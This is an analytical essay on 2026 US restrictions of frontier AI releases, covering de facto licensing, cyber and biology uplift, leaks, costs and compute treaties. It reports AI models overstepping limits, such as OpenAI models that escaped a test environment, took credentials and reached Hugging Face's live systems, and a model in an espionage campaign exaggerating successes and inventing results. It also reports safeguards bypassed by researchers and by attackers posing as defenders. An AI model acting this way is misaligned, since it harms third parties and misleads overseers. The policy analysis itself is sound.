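OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June. It said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners. The public release followed in July, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) had reported it would.

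Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that they were also withholding the thresholds and the list of trusted partners. People briefed on White House meetings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic split a release again in September, making Fable 5.1 generally available and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

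### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. Conner made the argument at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step creates a licence, but that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and indicates when the public may have it. The Center for American Progress usually opposes the Trump administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

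In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies that the White House approves private companies' releases. OpenAI did agree to its limits, and no statute would clearly have punished it for refusing. But it agreed two weeks after Anthropic had lost its newest product overnight, so it had good reason to expect that refusing would harm its business.

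Like the licensing of radioactive material, the system for restricting access to advanced AI includes vetting, conditions and revocation. But it has no published rules that applicants can read beforehand and no clear way to appeal, which makes it harder to tell whether officials are restricting the right models.

### Identifying a dangerous model

The June directive casts doubt on the premise that authorities can identify dangerous knowledge. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reports that every model the company tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

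Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. The letter gave no details of the security concern. On the public evidence, though, officials withdrew a product used around the world because of a capability that its competitors and a free Chinese model also had.

Cyber skill is difficult to classify because a defender has to find a flaw before repairing it. A request to look through some code for mistakes may come from its owner or from a thief. Anthropic now proposes to score each way round a model's safeguards on four points:

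1. how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
2. how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
4. how easily other people could find it.

The first point is the most useful because it brings in what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. An earlier American rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, contained a similar test. It put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since foreigners could already download something better. Officials who restricted encryption as a munition in the 1990s could ignore foreign alternatives. The Trump administration withdrew the 2025 rule in May of that year,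 before its main obligations took effect.

### Leaks, impostors and rival laboratories

The developer of a closed model has to prevent theft of its weights and keep impostors from using its services. The second task is harder because the developer wants customers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, used its coding model against about thirty organisations. The group used a commercial product, without stealing anything from Anthropic, and described its attacks as defensive security tests, much as GAO's investigators obtained a radioactive materials licence with a plausible story. Customers can also extract a model's knowledge through distillation, since each answer they receive can help train a rival model.

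Training methods may leak too. The philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security as strict as that at Los Alamos would leave rival AI teams close behind. But leaks may matter less than rediscovery. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if American companies stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

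A six-month wait corresponds to a rediscovery rate of 2 per year in the model of how long a secret lasts. With 1,000 insiders and the same illustrative leak rate as before, the secret would last 5.7 months on average, about nine days less than if no insider ever leaked it.

Two leading laboratories can reach the same result at even closer intervals. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its work. This was a mathematical result rather than a training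 method or a weapon, but if either company had tried to keep it secret, the other would soon have revealed it.

The best measurement of how far open-weight models trail comes from British and American government testers, who assessed Kimi K3's cyber skills in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe outcome achieved on 41 flaws in a browser component | 0 | About 20 |
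| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

This large gap overstates how much the restrictions deny an attacker, because the testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. The public versions block much of the offensive help these models could give, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker may therefore find Kimi K3 more useful, even though it is weaker.

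The American framework does nothing about this second source. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. Officials could then review American open-weight models before release, but because the framework is voluntary, reviewing Moonshot's models would still depend on the company's cooperation.

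### What a few months are worth

A lead of several months is short compared with the centuries for which the Byzantines kept Greek fire secret, but a company can repeat it with each stronger model by giving defenders a head start before it releases the model or a competitor matches it. Anthropic did this with Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months passed between the first restricted version and a public one with safeguards.

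Software suits this approach because its makers can send out patches quickly. The executive order also set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing flaws. If organisations patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, 12.5% are still exposed after three months and 1.6% after six.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Hospitals and small councils with old computers tend to be the last to fix them, and some never do. A head start protects these organisations only if someone else maintains their software. It would help even less against a biological threat, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software repair.

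### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

The 2025 espionage campaign is the best public evidence that AI can do skilled work for an attacker. The model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data, and the attackers broke into a small number of their targets. But the model also exaggerated its successes and invented some results, so people had to check its output. The attackers apparently had state backing and knew what to ask for, so the campaign shows that AI can save skilled attackers labour, but not that it can turn a novice into an expert.

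Models have improved quickly since. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. None of those models completed the whole attack, but by July the strongest closed models usually completed the attack on a different network, shown in the table, which would take a human expert about twenty hours.

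The real attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed still relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, which an ordinary criminal can exploit without AI. So it is doubtful that attackers need AI for any one break-in, but more plausible that they need it for a large number, because skilled people are scarce and a model can work on many targets at once.

Biology is a harder test because much of the necessary skill is tacit and people have to work with their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling part of virus research. Of those with AI models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, against 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but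 none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

By contrast, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. Together, the two trials suggest that AI helped more with explicit knowledge than with bench skill. However, both used models from 2025, and the cyber results show how much can change in a year, so a trial with current models might give different results.

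### Trusting those who keep access

A model can do harm even when a company keeps it internal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

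Woodward and Rogoyski object to the many news reports that described the models as having gone rogue, because they say this description shifts blame away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They argue that much of the near-term danger comes from how organisations deploy and contain models. Rules about public release would not have prevented this incident, because OpenAI was using the models internally.

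The government is also an insider, because it now has early access to the strongest models and a say in who else gets them. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats, or holding back a model while approving one from a company in which the president's family has invested. It offers no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a decision was made for security or as punishment.

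The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would address the fifth premise more directly than stricter secrecy could. Meanwhile, Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the executive order.

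### What the restrictions cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and businesses that relied on it had to stop in the middle of tasks. OpenAI complained that the government's process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. If attackers can use open models to find the same flaws that restricted models find, every week of delay leaves some defenders worse equipped.

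Safeguards hinder some legitimate users even when the model is available. The classifier that Anthropic added to satisfy the government blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless programming requests. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 malicious ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, which makes each mistake less disruptive.

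Woodward and Rogoyski are most concerned about American allies. Governments and companies abroad lost Fable 5 without notice or contractual remedy, and the French president warned that Europeans could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight. The directive gave allies a reason to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones.

They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded by building Galileo, China developed BeiDou, and Russia restored its ageing GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. US allies wanted an alternative even though they had not suffered a shutdown. A leading AI model may be harder to duplicate, because the cost of training one grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United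 States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power. Few countries could afford to build one alone.

The encryption controls of the 1990s, which Woodward and Rogoyski also cite as a failure, probably delayed strong encryption in mass products for several years, so calling them a failure is too simple. They are a closer parallel to restrictions on open-weight models than to those on a model kept on a company's own servers, which the company can switch off, as events in June 2026 showed.

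Countries that buy Chinese models also depend on a foreign government. Beijing could restrict access to its companies' future models, for example after someone used a model against Chinese interests. Countries could keep running the weights they already had, but those would soon fall behind newer models.

### Classifying AI research

Some writers would restrict the research as well as the models. Mark and Scher examine two ways to do this under American law. Approval regulation would require developers to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it, much as drug and aircraft makers need permission now. Research classification would let the government keep dangerous AI methods secret, with the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent.

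They expect approval regulation to survive a free speech challenge more easily, because they think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, as courts recognised in the encryption cases, but people don't read weights to learn what an author thinks. However, Congress would probably have to pass a new law, and an agency's procedures might be too slow for a field in which the best model changes every few months.

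Classifying research faces a greater legal obstacle, because ordering a scientist not to publish a paper is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In *The Progressive*, it was trying to block an article about the hydrogen bomb and could cite a specific statute, yet it never won a final ruling. A paper on more efficient training would rarely look as dangerous, and officials would have to explain how a general improvement leads to a particular catastrophe.

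The law on model weights is also unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

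Even a lawful system might not work. Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have indirectly helped keep the bomb from spreading, but most of the evidence suggests that politics, bad management and controls on materials mattered more. A born-secret rule for AI would also cover far more people than the nuclear one, since students and hobbyists do machine learning on ordinary computers. Foreign researchers would still be free to publish.

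### An international limit on computing

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every intellectual task, until someone knows how to make it safely. They mainly fear that such a system would escape human control, but they also expect a halt to reduce deliberate misuse.

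A proposed international agreement led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover models well behind today's best. Governments would track new chips, find existing ones and put any group of more than 16 leading chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

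The chip limit supports the ban fairly well. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a small group with 16 chips would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The group could reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² in a week, so it might evade monitoring.

Better algorithms would gradually undermine these limits. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after ten years a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that now takes about 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research, and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This brings back the problem of identification, because their plan can spare harmless research only if someone can tell which ideas lead towards superintelligence.

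Like the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the plan would control a scarce input that outsiders cannot easily make. Chips are less suited to such control than plutonium because companies already own many of them and use them for ordinary business. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up benefits of AI, could help authoritarian governments and might expose sensitive information to inspectors. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

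### What the nuclear analogy can support

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. These works disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that Szilard's campaign for secrecy had at best limited or ambiguous success, though it made physicists more aware of how others might use their work. Ord used the leaks from Los Alamos to argue that AI safety research should not wait until just before a powerful system arrives, because rivals would be too close for anyone to pause. Zaidi and Dafoe warned that secrecy can worsen an organisation's own decisions and damage the trust needed for cooperation.

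Other proposals are modelled on controls over nuclear materials. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, would have leading countries regulate their own AI, share its benefits widely and restrict what they supply to states that do not join. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead adapt nuclear deterrence, suggesting that rival powers might not race to build superintelligence if each could sabotage the other's project.

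Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology developed by private companies, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that an analogy can be useful even where the cases differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Hatz also argues that old plans, such as international ownership of uranium, make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

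This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to any particular policy. Hatz also chose works that draw on a nuclear case and make recommendations, so writers who think the comparison is useless are probably underrepresented.

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like and how each would gain from restraint.
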